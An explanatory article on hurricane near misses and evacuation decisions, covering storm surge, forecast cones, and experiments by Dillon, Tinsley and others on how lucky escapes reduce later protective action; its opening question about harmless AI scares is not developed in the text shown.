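# Hurricane near misses and later evacuation decisions, and whether harmless AI scares have the same effect

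## What is a hurricane near miss, and what does the decision to evacuate involve?

A hurricane near miss is a storm that had a real chance of killing people or wrecking property in some place but, largely by luck, did neither. Researchers study whether people who come through such a storm unharmed become less willing to evacuate for the next one. Experiments suggest that they often do, but the results of surveys of real evacuations partly conflict with this. A similar question is whether people become slower to act on the next warning about artificial intelligence after a run of AI scares, meaning events or disclosures that many people presented as signs of serious danger from AI but that ended without large-scale harm.

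### Deciding whether to leave

On Thursday, October 8, 2026, people in Navarre Beach, on the Florida Panhandle, had about a day to decide whether to leave before Hurricane Isaias arrived. Forecasters said the storm could bring waves of up to 25 feet, a storm surge of up to 7 feet and gusts of up to 95 miles an hour, and officials had ordered people out of much of the area. In WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026), one resident said her household was staying despite the mandatory order, because they lived in a brick house and traffic was already bad. Another woman was leaving because she worried about being trapped without power. Others, who had been through many hurricanes there, planned to stay. By Friday morning Isaias was a Category 3 storm on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which runs from 1 to 5. It weakened to Category 2 that afternoon before coming ashore near Destin, farther east along the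 coast, as Miller reported in *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall as extreme winds, heavy rain blast the Gulf* (2026).

Evacuation orders in Florida are mostly about water, while a brick house mainly helps against wind. Storm surge is a rise of the sea above the predicted tide, caused mainly by a hurricane's onshore winds. Over deep water, the winds set up a vertical circulation that does no damage. Near the coast, the seabed blocks the downward flow, so the water moves up and inland. The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Overview* describes surge as the leading cause of death in hurricanes and attributes 41 deaths to it in Hurricane Ian in 2022. The height of the surge at a given place depends on the storm's strength, size, forward speed and angle of approach, and on the shape of the coast and seabed. Very small changes in the storm can change the surge a great deal, so who floods depends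 heavily on chance.

Florida's evacuation zones are based on surge risk and lettered A to F. People in Zone A, generally the most exposed, usually have to leave first. The state's guide, *Know Your Zone, Know Your Home*, tells people in an ordered zone to go "no matter what", but says that people outside both the ordered zones and other flood-prone areas may be safer at home if the building is sound. Pinellas County's *Evacuation*, however, tells mobile home residents always to leave, wherever they live, because of the wind. As a storm approaches, emergency managers choose which zones to clear based on its intensity, path and speed, and on the tides, according to the *Disaster Management Manual* of PIARC, the World Road Association. *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Florida's governor ordered evacuations in seven counties,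 while a mandatory order in Baldwin County, Alabama, covered only tourists and other non-residents.

Officials may recommend a voluntary evacuation or order a mandatory one, but some Florida counties have stopped using the terms "voluntary" and "mandatory". The emergency director of coastal Levy County said in Florida Storms' *Everything you need to know about getting an evacuation order* (2022) that calling every evacuation simply an evacuation "cuts out a lot of confusion". A mandatory order does not guarantee that anyone will come for people who ignore it. When Hurricane Idalia flooded parts of Pinellas County in 2023, rescue teams helped dozens of people who had stayed, but only once it was safe enough to go out.

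People have to do all this while nobody knows exactly where the storm will go. The forecast cone, the white funnel on most hurricane maps, shows the probable track of the storm's centre. Forecasters draw a circle around the centre's expected position at each of several future times, and the cone encloses all the circles. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the previous five years, so the centre ends up outside the circle about one time in three. Many people mistake the cone for the width of the storm or the area it will damage, as the meteorologist Jeff Masters explains in Pierre-Louis's *These 3 hurricane misconceptions can be dangerous*. Surge and wind can reach well beyond the cone.

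Many people who sensibly evacuate will come home to a dry house, because forecasters cannot pinpoint where a storm will strike when people need to decide. Their evacuation is called unnecessary, though that can be known only in hindsight. Forecasters issue a storm surge watch, the notice that life-threatening flooding is possible, roughly 48 hours ahead. In 2026 the Atlantic circle for 48 hours ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles, so it is about 143 ordinary miles across. *Hurricane Experience Levels of Coastal County Populations* (Hebert, Taylor and Case, 1984), a National Hurricane Center memorandum, estimates that a hurricane's core directly hits only about 50 miles of coast on average. By this rough comparison, if a storm heads straight for land, the stretch of coast where its centre may plausibly arrive is nearly three times as long as the stretch its core will strike. Storms vary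 a lot in size, however, and surge can be deadly outside the core.

Leaving is also a burden. People have to think about work, pets, relatives who need care, transport and savings, as the risk researcher Craig Trumbo notes in *Do I stay or do I go?*. They also need somewhere to sleep, and hotels may be full or refuse animals. Pinellas County points out that people only need to get outside the area under the order, which may mean a short drive to a friend's house. Evacuations can still be very large, and the Miami Herald reports that more than 6 million Floridians were under evacuation orders for Hurricane Irma in 2017. Large evacuations can themselves be dangerous. Bruess, in *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast* (2026), counts the one in Southeast Texas in 2005 among the worst-executed in American history. The household in the brick house therefore had reason to worry about traffic,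 although brick would not protect it from surge.

### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is usually defined as an event that has a nontrivial probability of ending in disaster but does not because "good fortune intervenes". This definition comes from *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, whose experiments began the modern research on the subject. A storm that never had a real chance of hurting anyone in a town is therefore not a near miss for that town. A strong storm held back by a sea wall is not a near miss either, because the wall prevented the disaster rather than luck.

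The group's wording has varied a little. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) required only that chance "played a role" in averting failure. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), they wrote that people avoid the bad outcome "largely by chance", and gave the examples of a storm that dissipates at the last minute and a bomb that fails to detonate. The later wording is better for hurricanes, because chance plays some role in nearly every storm.

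Hurricane Irma was a clear near miss in 2017, when its track wobbled about 30 miles to the east as it moved up Florida's southwest coast. According to WeatherNation's *Hurricanes*, that wobble spared the shore from Naples to the Cape Coral area a surge of more than 9 feet above ground level. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) write that people can see such a lucky escape either as a disaster that did not occur (a resilient near miss) or as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss).

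Most cases are harder to classify, because a near miss depends partly on what could have happened, which nobody can observe. When a feared harm doesn't occur, the danger may have been smaller than people thought, their precautions may have worked, or they may have been lucky. Only the lucky cases are near misses in the strict sense. People who learn that they overestimated a danger should worry less about it, and people whose precautions worked should keep taking them. People who were lucky should do neither more nor less than the original risk justified.

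Residents can easily mistake luck for an overestimate. Before a storm, forecasters publish a map of potential surge flooding. The mapped heights represent a reasonable worst case, with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded at any given place (National Hurricane Center, 2026). If the map is accurate, the water will stay at or below the mapped height about nine times out of ten. A resident who expected 7 feet of water and got 2 may feel that the forecasters exaggerated, even though the forecast was sound.

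People also tend to overlook precautions that work. In *Interpreting near misses* (2014), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman observes that people who have never had a serious accident come to see safety precautions as unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong. He also thinks it is surprisingly hard to tell a warning from a false alarm, even afterwards. In the ordinary sense, a false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted event. A false alarm can also be a near miss. If a hurricane had a one-in-three chance of hitting a town and turned away, the town was in real danger even though the predicted strike never happened.

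Several explanations can also apply to a single house. Suppose the brick house in Navarre Beach came through Isaias undamaged. Its walls may have helped by withstanding the wind. But the family would also have been lucky that the storm weakened on Friday afternoon and that it made landfall to the east, which left Navarre Beach on the side where a hurricane's core usually reaches less far along the coast. The family could easily attribute the whole outcome to the brick.

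### Four kinds of hurricane experience

Surveys often ask people whether they have experienced a hurricane, or how many. People who say yes may have had any of at least four kinds of experience, which give them quite different reasons to feel safe.

Some people waited at home for a storm that turned away. The forecast did not come true in their town, and they learned almost nothing about how their house would stand up to a hurricane. Others stayed and were unharmed when the storm struck as forecast. They have first-hand evidence that staying was survivable, at least in that storm and at that address, though that evidence may be good or they may just have been lucky.

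Other people evacuate, and the storm misses the place they left. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha passed South Carolina and hit North Carolina, so people who had left the South Carolina coast had evacuated unnecessarily. They had paid for the trip with no visible benefit. If they resented anything, it may have been the officials or the trip, and they may have feared hurricanes as much as before.

Other people experience only the edge of a hurricane and believe they have been through its full force. The director of the National Hurricane Center once interrupted a meeting in Key West to correct an official who said the city had been through Irma, a Category 4 hurricane, without trouble. According to WFTV's *National Hurricane Center director*, the strongest gust at Key West's airport was 82 miles an hour. Category 1 begins at sustained winds of 74 miles an hour.

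This last history used to be very common and probably still is. Hebert and colleagues classified hurricane strikes on every coastal county from Texas to Maine as direct hits, in which the hurricane's core passed over the county, or indirect hits, in which the storm's outer parts brought hurricane-force winds or tides at least 4 to 5 feet above normal. They then compared each county's 1980 population with its population at the time of its last direct hit by a major hurricane (Category 3 or above) since 1900, and counted the growth as people who had never experienced such a hit. By this count, 31 million of 40 million coastal residents, or 78 percent, had never experienced a direct hit from a major hurricane. In Florida the figure was almost 85 percent. The method ignores people who moved away and were replaced, so the true share was probably higher, and the figures are now more than four decades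 old. The memorandum's main conclusion, which does not depend on the exact percentage, is that most people who go through a hurricane experience a weak one or the fringe of a strong one, and come away with a false sense of security.

A survey that combines these groups can easily show no average effect of experience, even if experience has made some people more willing to evacuate and others less willing.

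### How experience enters the decision

Disaster researchers often describe the decision to evacuate with the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell and Perry revised in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012). The model starts with warnings, sights and sounds such as rising water, and social cues such as neighbours packing their cars. If people receive, attend to and understand this information, it shapes their beliefs about the threat, the actions open to them and the people giving the warning. They then decide whether the threat is real, whether they need protection, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to act now. Few people go through all these steps in order. A very credible official may get them to leave at once with no explanation, while an ambiguous warning may keep them searching for information until it is too late to go. Even after deciding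 to leave, a family may be unable to go because it has no car, no safe route or nowhere to stay.

In this model, past experience affects the decision mainly by changing what people believe about the threat. Lindell and Perry report that the harm people expect to suffer is related to how recent, frequent and intense their own experience of the hazard has been. These beliefs are called risk perception, which includes how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, and how much it worries them. Trumbo thinks that emotion often determines the final decision. Experience can also change response efficacy, the belief that an action such as evacuating would reduce the harm. Someone who once spent a night stuck on a highway while evacuating might doubt that leaving helps but still consider hurricanes just as dangerous. In most studies, people with higher risk perception are more likely to evacuate,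 but Lindell and Perry found that beliefs about the action or about the authorities sometimes matter more.

The model helps separate two effects that people often confuse. In the near-miss effect, people take less protective action after a near miss that left no sign of harm, because they now believe the threat is milder. Dillon argues in *Close encounters* that they come to see the storm as less dangerous, while their estimate of its likelihood stays about the same. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to warnings because earlier ones proved false. They trust the forecasters or officials less, but may be as afraid of a real hurricane as before.

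A person under the near-miss effect can fully believe the forecast and still stay, whereas a person under the cry-wolf effect doubts the forecast but might leave quickly on seeing the water rise. The person's history partly determines which effect is possible. Someone who stayed through a direct strike did not get a false warning, so any new confidence has to come from the hazard seeming milder. After a storm that turned away, either effect could lead people to stay, so a lower evacuation rate alone would not show which one was responsible. Better forecasts would help against distrust, but they would do little for a resident who trusts the forecast and thinks the house can withstand the storm.

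Even a clear measurement of these beliefs would not show who will evacuate, because people who want to leave do not always do so. In many studies, researchers describe an imaginary storm and ask people what they would do. The answers are evacuation intentions, given by people who do not have to find a hotel that takes dogs or sit in traffic on Interstate 65. Lindell and Perry conclude that when people do not do what they intended, an obstacle has usually prevented them.

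## Do people who know of an earlier near miss choose to stay?

Dillon and Tinsley first tested the effect of near misses using space missions, and later using hurricanes. In 2008 they argued that organisations seem to learn from obvious failures but have more trouble learning from near misses, because managers count near misses as successes and then feel safer. In 2011, they and Cronin found that people who knew of an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance and less willing to evacuate from a hurricane.

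### Near misses counted as successes

In the first 2008 study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings to managers with successful missions and managers with near misses. Both sets of ratings differed significantly from those given to managers who failed.

Chance made much of the difference between the near miss and the failure, so anyone judging the manager by the risk taken would have rated the two much alike. The raters seem to have judged by the outcome instead. NASA staff did too, even though their employer runs such missions. Dillon and Tinsley saw this as a missed chance to learn, because nobody holds the manager to account for a decision that nearly ended badly. *Lessons learned in blood* (Tinsley, 2023) applied the argument to man-made disasters. Organisations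 could use near misses to prevent disasters but often do not. Dysfunctional leaders are sometimes at fault, but Tinsley thinks more basic psychological factors also contribute.

The next experiments put participants in charge of a mission, because how people rate someone else's decision does not show what they would do themselves. On screen, they entered each day's operations, pressed buttons for more information and saw estimates of damage to the wheels. In one experiment, both groups saw the same data on failures. Only the near-miss group also read a final paragraph, according to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option because the risk seemed lower to them.

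### Calculated risk and felt risk

One possible explanation for this result is that people with near-miss information reasonably used it as evidence to revise their estimate of the danger, which statisticians call Bayesian updating. Suppose a manager thinks a part is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 percent or 10 percent per mission. The manager's overall estimate is then 5.5 percent. Three missions without a failure are somewhat more likely if the rate is 1 percent, so the estimate should fall, but only to about 4.9 percent. A manager who then took slightly more risk would be following the evidence.

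Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not account well for their findings. They distinguished calculated risk, the statistical chance of failure, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. Near-miss information lowered felt risk but did not necessarily lower people's estimates of the probability. For example, someone who has driven the same icy road home for ten winters might know its accident rate and still not slow down.

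The two researchers suggested that each kind of risk comes from a different kind of thinking. In rule-based thinking, people work through the numbers they have. In associative thinking, they connect the present situation with similar ones they remember, and the feeling attached to those memories carries over. A near miss adds a memory of a situation that ended well, so it can change how a new one feels without changing any of the numbers. The researchers offered this explanation as speculation, and it is much less certain than the finding that people chose the riskier option.

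### Buying flood insurance

In the first hurricane study, published in 2011, Dillon and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and to choose whether to buy flood insurance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the design in a news item, *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). The roughly 100 participants were a mix of MBA students and people interested in risk. One group received no information about past near misses, a second learned of one the previous year, and a third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

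People who knew about near misses were less likely to buy the insurance. According to a press release on Newswise, they also chose less cover, and in some cases none. In the scenario they had only just bought the house and had never been through a storm there, so a short account of earlier storms was enough to change what they chose.

People with real insurance policies seem to behave similarly. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) cites field data that Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978, which suggested that people who escape flood damage by luck become more willing to let their policies lapse. Those people were deciding about their own money and homes. But people also drop insurance because premiums rise or money is short, and field data cannot easily separate these reasons from the effect of a lucky escape. The 2011 experiment could, because its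 groups differed in what they knew about earlier storms.

The sample was small, with about 33 people in each group if the 100 were split evenly. A comparison between two groups of that size has a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 50 and 82 percent buying insurance, but it would often miss a smaller one. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

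Dillon and colleagues found the effect both in participants from the general population and in those with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. In the press release, the second group are "professional risk experts", a stronger description than the researchers' own. A hurricane forecaster or a county emergency director might react differently from people with an interest in risk. The general participants may not have been typical either, since ASIS International describes them as MBA students, and the people who have to decide whether to evacuate the coast include retirees and families in mobile homes. If the 100 participants were split evenly across three conditions and two populations, there would be only about 17 in each combination, so the study could hardly have shown whether people who knew more about risk were somewhat less affected.

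### Evacuating when the odds are known

In the second 2011 study, participants from the same two pools had to decide whether to evacuate as a hurricane approached. Only some had information about an earlier near miss. Dillon and colleagues also varied the stated probability that the hurricane would cause damage. People with near-miss information were again less willing to evacuate, and the researchers describe the effect as strong.

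Stating the probability addresses the innocent explanation from the space missions. Without it, participants who read about a harmless storm might reasonably have inferred that hurricanes seldom do damage in that area, and so been less willing to leave. Because both groups were given the same probability, a difference between them cannot come from different beliefs about the odds, provided that people accept the figure.

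A simple rule shows what is left to explain the difference. Someone who weighs up the decision strictly should leave when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of damage, L is how bad it would be to be at home when the damage happens, and C is the burden of leaving. Suppose the stated chance of damage is 10 percent and a family finds leaving about as bad as losing $1,000. They should leave if being caught at home would be worse than losing $10,000. If they think it would be as bad as losing $20,000, they go. If a harmless storm has led them to think of it as more like losing $5,000, they stay. In both cases they believe that the chance of damage is 10 percent.

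The researchers had good reason to use more than one probability. A single one might have been so low that nearly everyone stayed, or so high that nearly everyone left, whatever they had read. Either result would hide an effect of near misses. It also helped to tell participants the chance of damage. If they had known only the chance that the hurricane would arrive, they could have accepted it and still reasoned that houses in the area must be sturdy. Even knowing the chance of damage, they could still think that any damage would be minor, which would make L smaller.

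Participants may not believe the probability stated in a scenario. Someone who has just read that earlier storms did no harm may treat a stated 10 percent chance of damage as if it were 5 percent. That person would be lowering the odds, which is closer to distrusting the forecast than to seeing the hazard as milder. To rule this out, researchers have to ask participants how likely they think the damage is, as well as what they would do.

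Dillon has not described the effect entirely consistently. The press release on Newswise quotes Dillon as saying that people may accept that a near miss depended on chance and yet come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". This sounds like a change in how likely they think harm is. In the later essay, Dillon says that memories of the near miss make the danger seem milder. People who underestimate the chance of damage may need a clearer explanation of the odds, while people who accept the odds but expect little harm need to know what the water could do to them.

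### What imaginary storms leave out

According to *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* (2013), hurricanes are rare enough that researchers can seldom study how residents prepare while a storm is approaching. This is partly why they use imaginary storms. Experiments also let researchers decide who learns about the near miss. In a real town, people who have sat through three hurricanes may be older than newcomers, own stronger houses, or have less money for a hotel, and any of these could affect whether they leave.

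The participants in 2011 had read about a near miss rather than lived through one. Descriptions of the research often obscure this difference. The paper's own abstract refers to people who "have experienced a similar situation", and the press release uses similar language. A real near miss can involve days of watching the forecast, a night of listening to the wind, and perhaps a week without power. Some people would remember that as proof that they can cope, and others would never want to repeat it. A sentence reporting that a storm did no damage leaves all of this out, so reading about a near miss could have a stronger or weaker effect than living through one.

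Leaving also cost the participants nothing, and staying put them in no physical danger. This cannot explain the difference between the groups, since it was true of both, but it could well affect how large the difference would be in a real storm. When leaving is easy, even a mildly worried family may go, so a small drop in worry changes little, but the same drop may be enough to keep the family at home when leaving is expensive.

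The wording may also have influenced people. In the 2008 mission experiment, the groups' screens differed by one paragraph, which makes for a clean comparison. But people tend to assume that everything in a short scenario is there for a reason. They may take a paragraph about harmless near misses as a hint that the danger is small, or guess what the researcher hopes to find and go along with it. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. A resident deciding about a real storm has many other things to consider and may think little about the last near miss.

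In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, people who read about a near miss with no negative consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about one with obvious negative details. Both groups read about an earlier storm, so the mention of one cannot fully explain their choices. The choice also depended heavily on how researchers described the storm. People who live through the same real near miss may remember it quite differently, for example if the storm brought a tree down beside one house but left the house next door untouched.

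The participants in these scenarios also decided alone. Dillon points out that people's real preparations depend partly on what their neighbours decide, and suggests studying groups in which some members have had reassuring near misses and others alarming ones. If families follow the most confident household, one lucky escape could keep several of them at home, though a frightened neighbour could lead others to leave.

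### Repeating and extending the experiments

In a new hurricane experiment in the 2015 work, Dillon and Tinsley again found that people with information about a harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than people with no information. This makes it less likely that the 2011 result was a fluke of one sample. But the researchers were the same and the threat was again hypothetical, so the problems with hypothetical choices remain.

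Other researchers have reported similar reactions. Heinrich and colleagues mention a 2013 scenario study of cyberattacks by Rosoff, Cui and John. Kirshner (2021), who is outside Dillon's group, built on the effect in four studies, published in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*. Construal level is how abstractly or concretely someone is thinking. A person thinking concretely about a storm might picture last year's water stopping at the doorstep, while a person thinking abstractly might consider what hurricanes do in general. Kirshner expected concrete thinkers to rely more on the details of the case at hand and to neglect the base rate, which is how often such events end badly overall.

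The first two studies again asked people to judge a project manager who had a near miss. People who tended to think more abstractly judged the manager more harshly. People whom Kirshner prompted to think concretely rated the manager higher than those prompted to think abstractly. The third study covered personal decisions about natural disasters, and its results supported the idea that people were neglecting the base rate. In the fourth, decisions also depended on how long ago the near miss happened.

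These studies extend the original experiments rather than repeating them exactly, but they show the same kind of reaction in work by a different researcher. They also suggest a somewhat different explanation. In Dillon's account, people keep their estimate of the likelihood but judge the consequences to be less serious. In Kirshner's, they give too little weight to the general odds because a vivid case distracts them. Both could be true of the same person, since someone who can repeat the forecast probability correctly may still ignore it when deciding.

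### Experiments with real money

The evidence is different when participants have money at stake. Heinrich and colleagues ran an experiment in which 160 people each played 18 rounds. In every round, a wheel with 18 fields spun, and if it stopped on the single black field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of the experiment's currency. With a 1 in 18 chance of losing, the expected loss was 1 unit, which was therefore the fair price of insurance. A near-loss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the black one. Participants knew the size of the loss and could see the odds on the wheel, so a near-loss gave them no new information. At the end, the researchers paid people according to the result of one randomly chosen round. Participants earned about 20 euros on average.

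Half of the participants could buy insurance, and the other half already had it and could sell it. Some participants decided privately. Each buyer among them named the highest price they would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If that price was no higher than the buyer's limit, the buyer got the insurance at the random price. The limit affected whether buyers got the insurance but not what they paid, so their best strategy was to name what it was worth to them. Other participants traded in a market of eight people, where their offers could affect the price.

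In the private version, near-losses did not significantly change how much people valued insurance. In the market, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, the opposite of the near-miss effect. They offered about 0.26 units more, compared with an average offer of about 2.2 units across the experiment. Heinrich and colleagues think buyers were partly responding to what they expected other people to do. Someone who knows the odds are the same may still bid more if others seem likely to be nervous. A third version kept the private pricing but let people see one another's offers. The change after a near-loss was not significant there, but it also did not differ significantly from the change in the market, so seeing other people's offers may partly explain the higher offers in the market.

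The private version is the closest to the 2011 insurance study, but it had only 32 participants, 16 of them buyers. After a near-loss, the buyers' offers fell by an estimated 0.15 units, with a standard error of 0.11. A rough 95 percent range runs from a fall of nearly 0.4 units, close to a fifth of what these buyers usually offered, to a rise of less than 0.1. The experiment therefore shows no sign of a large near-miss effect among people who know the odds and have money at stake, but a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

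A near-loss on a wheel also differs from a hurricane that does no harm. The black field is beside the pointer, so the spin may look like a loss that almost happened. Heinrich and colleagues raise this possibility but call it speculative. They also describe another paid roulette-wheel experiment, by Wu and colleagues (2017), in which people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the loss and less cautious when it stopped just after it. The near-losses in the insurance experiment happened to be mostly of the first kind. If the wheel had more often stopped just past the black field, buyers might have offered less.

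Paying participants may also explain part of the disagreement. Heinrich and colleagues contrast their paid task with the earlier hypothetical scenarios, although the contrast is not quite complete because one screen in the Dillon and Tinsley supplement described payoffs to students. Wu and colleagues also paid people in their roulette experiment and still found more risk-taking after some near-losses, so payment alone does not seem to eliminate the effect.

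A much larger dataset comes from *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022), which pooled seven earlier experiments with 841 undergraduates. They played a computer game for 400 rounds, picking a house in one of three villages each round, and received a bonus based on their points. One village was safe. In another, disasters struck in 1 round out of 100 and damaged about 90 percent of the houses. In the third, they struck in 1 round out of 10 but damaged only about 9 percent. A house in either risky village therefore had the same 0.9 percent chance of damage per round. The screen showed the frequency and scale of the disasters throughout.

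Players knew the odds but still chose the risky villages 48 percent of the time in the half of the game where those villages paid about 25 percent less on average than the safe one. Stating the odds in an experiment allows a fair comparison between groups, but it does not ensure that people will act on the odds.

When a disaster hit other houses in a player's village but missed the player's own, the share of players who moved on the next round rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare disasters and by 8 points in the one with frequent disasters. After a direct hit, the increases were 53 and 45 points. A disaster in another village had no significant effect. Players lost points for moving, so they had a reason not to do it casually. But the figures include moves to another house in the same village, where the odds of being hit were identical, so some moves that look like precautions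 did not reduce the danger.

These seven experiments also give reason to be cautious about small studies. Two of them, published in 2016, appeared to show that people take more risks when they learn about disasters in every village than when they learn only about those in their own. Some of the same researchers then ran a registered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, and did not find the predicted increase among 242 participants. The original hurricane study addressed a different question, but its sample was also small, and its result would be more secure if a large registered replication confirmed it.

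The game's results don't refute the near-miss effect, because its near misses left blackened houses all around the player. Obvious signs of harm also made people more protective in the 2015 hurricane experiment. The game had no equivalent of a storm that came close but left no visible damage, since a round without a disaster looked like any other quiet round.

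## Which near misses reassure people and which alarm them?

Suppose a hurricane knocks over an oak, and the trunk lands a few feet from a family's bedroom wall. The family could truthfully say that the storm did their house no harm, or that the tree would have come through the roof if it had fallen at a slightly different angle. If they dwell on the first, they have had what Tinsley and colleagues call a resilient near miss, and will probably feel safer when the next storm comes. If they dwell on the second, they have had a vulnerable near miss, and will probably feel more exposed. The neighbours went through the same wind and could easily have lost a tree too, but they have nothing in their untouched yard to remind them of that.

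### How the same event can reassure or alarm

Dillon writes that people can interpret any near miss as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. One of Dillon's examples is a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. The owner may decide that the slope is safe, or may notice that only a few trees kept the mud out. Sandman likewise treats the difference between reassuring and alarming near misses more as a matter of how people see the event than of what kind of event it was.

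People can slip into the reassuring view without noticing. Sandman points out that every nurse has seen plenty of breaches of infection control rules that led to no infection. Too often, nurses conclude that infection control is forgiving, not that they need to be more careful. That belief may do little harm for years and then become life-threatening when the pathogen is Ebola. Coastal residents who have come safely through several Category 1 hurricanes can make the same mistake when deciding whether to evacuate for a Category 4, which is much stronger.

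Something similar happened after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, when officials warned of aftershocks. According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, Mileti and O'Brien found that residents who had come through the first earthquake without substantial damage tended to infer that later shocks would also do little. Mileti and O'Brien called this normalization bias. The inference was partly reasonable, since aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake. But a building that has survived one shock may be weaker when the next arrives, and an aftershock can be centred closer to the building.

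These residents knew the earthquake was dangerous, because it had collapsed part of a freeway in Oakland, but their own intact homes apparently influenced them more than the damage elsewhere. By contrast, players in the computer game that Liang and colleagues analysed became more likely to move when a disaster hit other houses in their village. Distance may explain the difference, because people may find it easier to imagine themselves in a ruined house next door than on a freeway across the bay. If so, a hurricane that wrecks a town 40 miles away might do little to alarm people whose own street is undamaged.

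### Evacuations, cruises and oil drilling

Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged people to take precautions. The pattern held in three situations (a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling) and among people with different amounts of real expertise in dealing with hazards.

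The effect appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a cruise and stopping work on an oil rig, which suggests that near misses change how people judge danger more generally. If it had appeared only in evacuation, the explanation might have been something peculiar to leaving home, such as a fear of looters or a dislike of shelters. The three decisions also involve different losses. A family that evacuates pays for petrol and perhaps a hotel, while someone who gives up a cruise loses a holiday they may have already paid for. Stopping work on an oil rig costs the company money, and whoever makes the decision may have to defend it to a manager who sees only the lost production.

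The 2011 hurricane experiments by Dillon and colleagues could show little about whether expertise protects people from the effect. The 2012 results, which came from people with a mix of expertise, make it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake that only novices make.

Dillon thinks a near miss mainly changes people's estimate of L in the rule p × L > C, where L is how bad it would be to be at home when the damage happens. A family would set L higher if it pictured a tree trunk coming through the bedroom ceiling than if it remembered only a clean yard.

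The oak could also raise the family's estimate of p, the chance of damage. After watching one tree fall, they might reasonably think that others on the property are likely to fall too.

### Cancelling the reassurance or going beyond it

When a near miss leaves no sign of harm, people seem to find it reassuring by default, because they can see the good outcome but have to imagine the disaster. Signs of harm make the disaster easier to imagine. Dillon describes such signs as extra information that counteracts the reassurance, because people come to associate the hazard with being vulnerable.

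It is less clear whether an alarming near miss makes people more careful than having no near miss. In the 2015 hurricane experiment, people who read about a near miss with obvious signs of harm protected themselves more than people who read about a harmless one, but so did people who read about no near miss. The signs of harm therefore removed the reassurance, but they may not have made people any more careful than those who read about no near miss.

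As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of people who know of no near miss would evacuate, but only 45 percent of people who have read about a harmless one. If 60 percent of people who have read about a fallen tree would evacuate, the tree has only cancelled the reassurance. If 75 percent would, it has made people more careful than they would be if they knew of no near miss. Either way, the people who read about the tree are much more likely to evacuate than those who read about the harmless near miss, so comparing only those two groups can't show which effect occurred.

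If talk of damage only cancels false reassurance, emergency managers can remind residents of what almost happened without much fear of an overreaction. If it leaves people more worried than they would have been without the near miss, it could get more of them out of the surge zones, but it might also lead people in sturdy houses well inland to evacuate on the same roads.

### Optimism and willingness to take risks

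A harmless near miss might make people bolder or just more hopeful. Dillon and Tinsley examined both possibilities in a 2015 experiment by measuring each participant's risk propensity (a general willingness to take risks) and general optimism (the expectation that things will turn out well).

Average willingness to take risks was similar across the groups, whatever people had read about earlier storms. People more willing to take risks may well take fewer precautions, but that could not explain why the groups chose differently. Optimism did depend on the type of near miss, and it helped to explain the choices. People who read about an escape with no obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and took less protective action.

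Statisticians call this pattern mediation. An analysis of it estimates how much the near miss changes optimism (a) and how much optimism changes the choice among people who read the same account (b). In the simplest case, the part of the effect that runs through optimism is

a × b

Optimism can mediate the effect of a near miss without explaining all of it. Suppose that reading about a harmless near miss raises optimism by 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and that each extra point makes people 10 percentage points less likely to take protective action. Optimism would then reduce protective action by 5 percentage points. If the near miss reduced it by 15 percentage points in total, optimism would explain a third of the effect.

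The evidence for the second step is also weaker than for the first. The researchers controlled what people read, so they can be fairly confident that the near-miss account changed optimism. But they did not control optimism, so people might have reported feeling optimistic because they had already decided that the storm was mild. A stronger test would change optimism directly, for example by asking some participants to write about the best future they can imagine before everyone reads the same hurricane scenario. If optimism drives the choice, those participants should take fewer precautions than the others.

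The change in optimism is a little surprising. Psychologists usually treat general optimism as a fairly stable trait, and a short account of an earlier storm should not change it much. People's answers may have reflected a passing mood, or they may have answered with the hurricane still in mind. In that case, the higher optimism may be much the same as the milder sense of danger that Dillon describes in the later essay. But an optimist may expect the storm to turn away as well as expecting little damage if it comes, so the result fits a change in p as well as a change in L.

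### Messages meant to offset a near miss

If a harmless near miss makes people too hopeful, a good warning might correct this. In a second experiment in their 2015 work, Dillon and Tinsley tested how far messages about the hazard's risk could offset the influence of near misses. Dillon later advised that facts alone may not be enough. People who have had different near misses will evaluate the same costs and calculated risk differently, so the story that accompanies the facts matters too. Dillon also says that people who have had a reassuring near miss may need extra information about the harm a storm could do.

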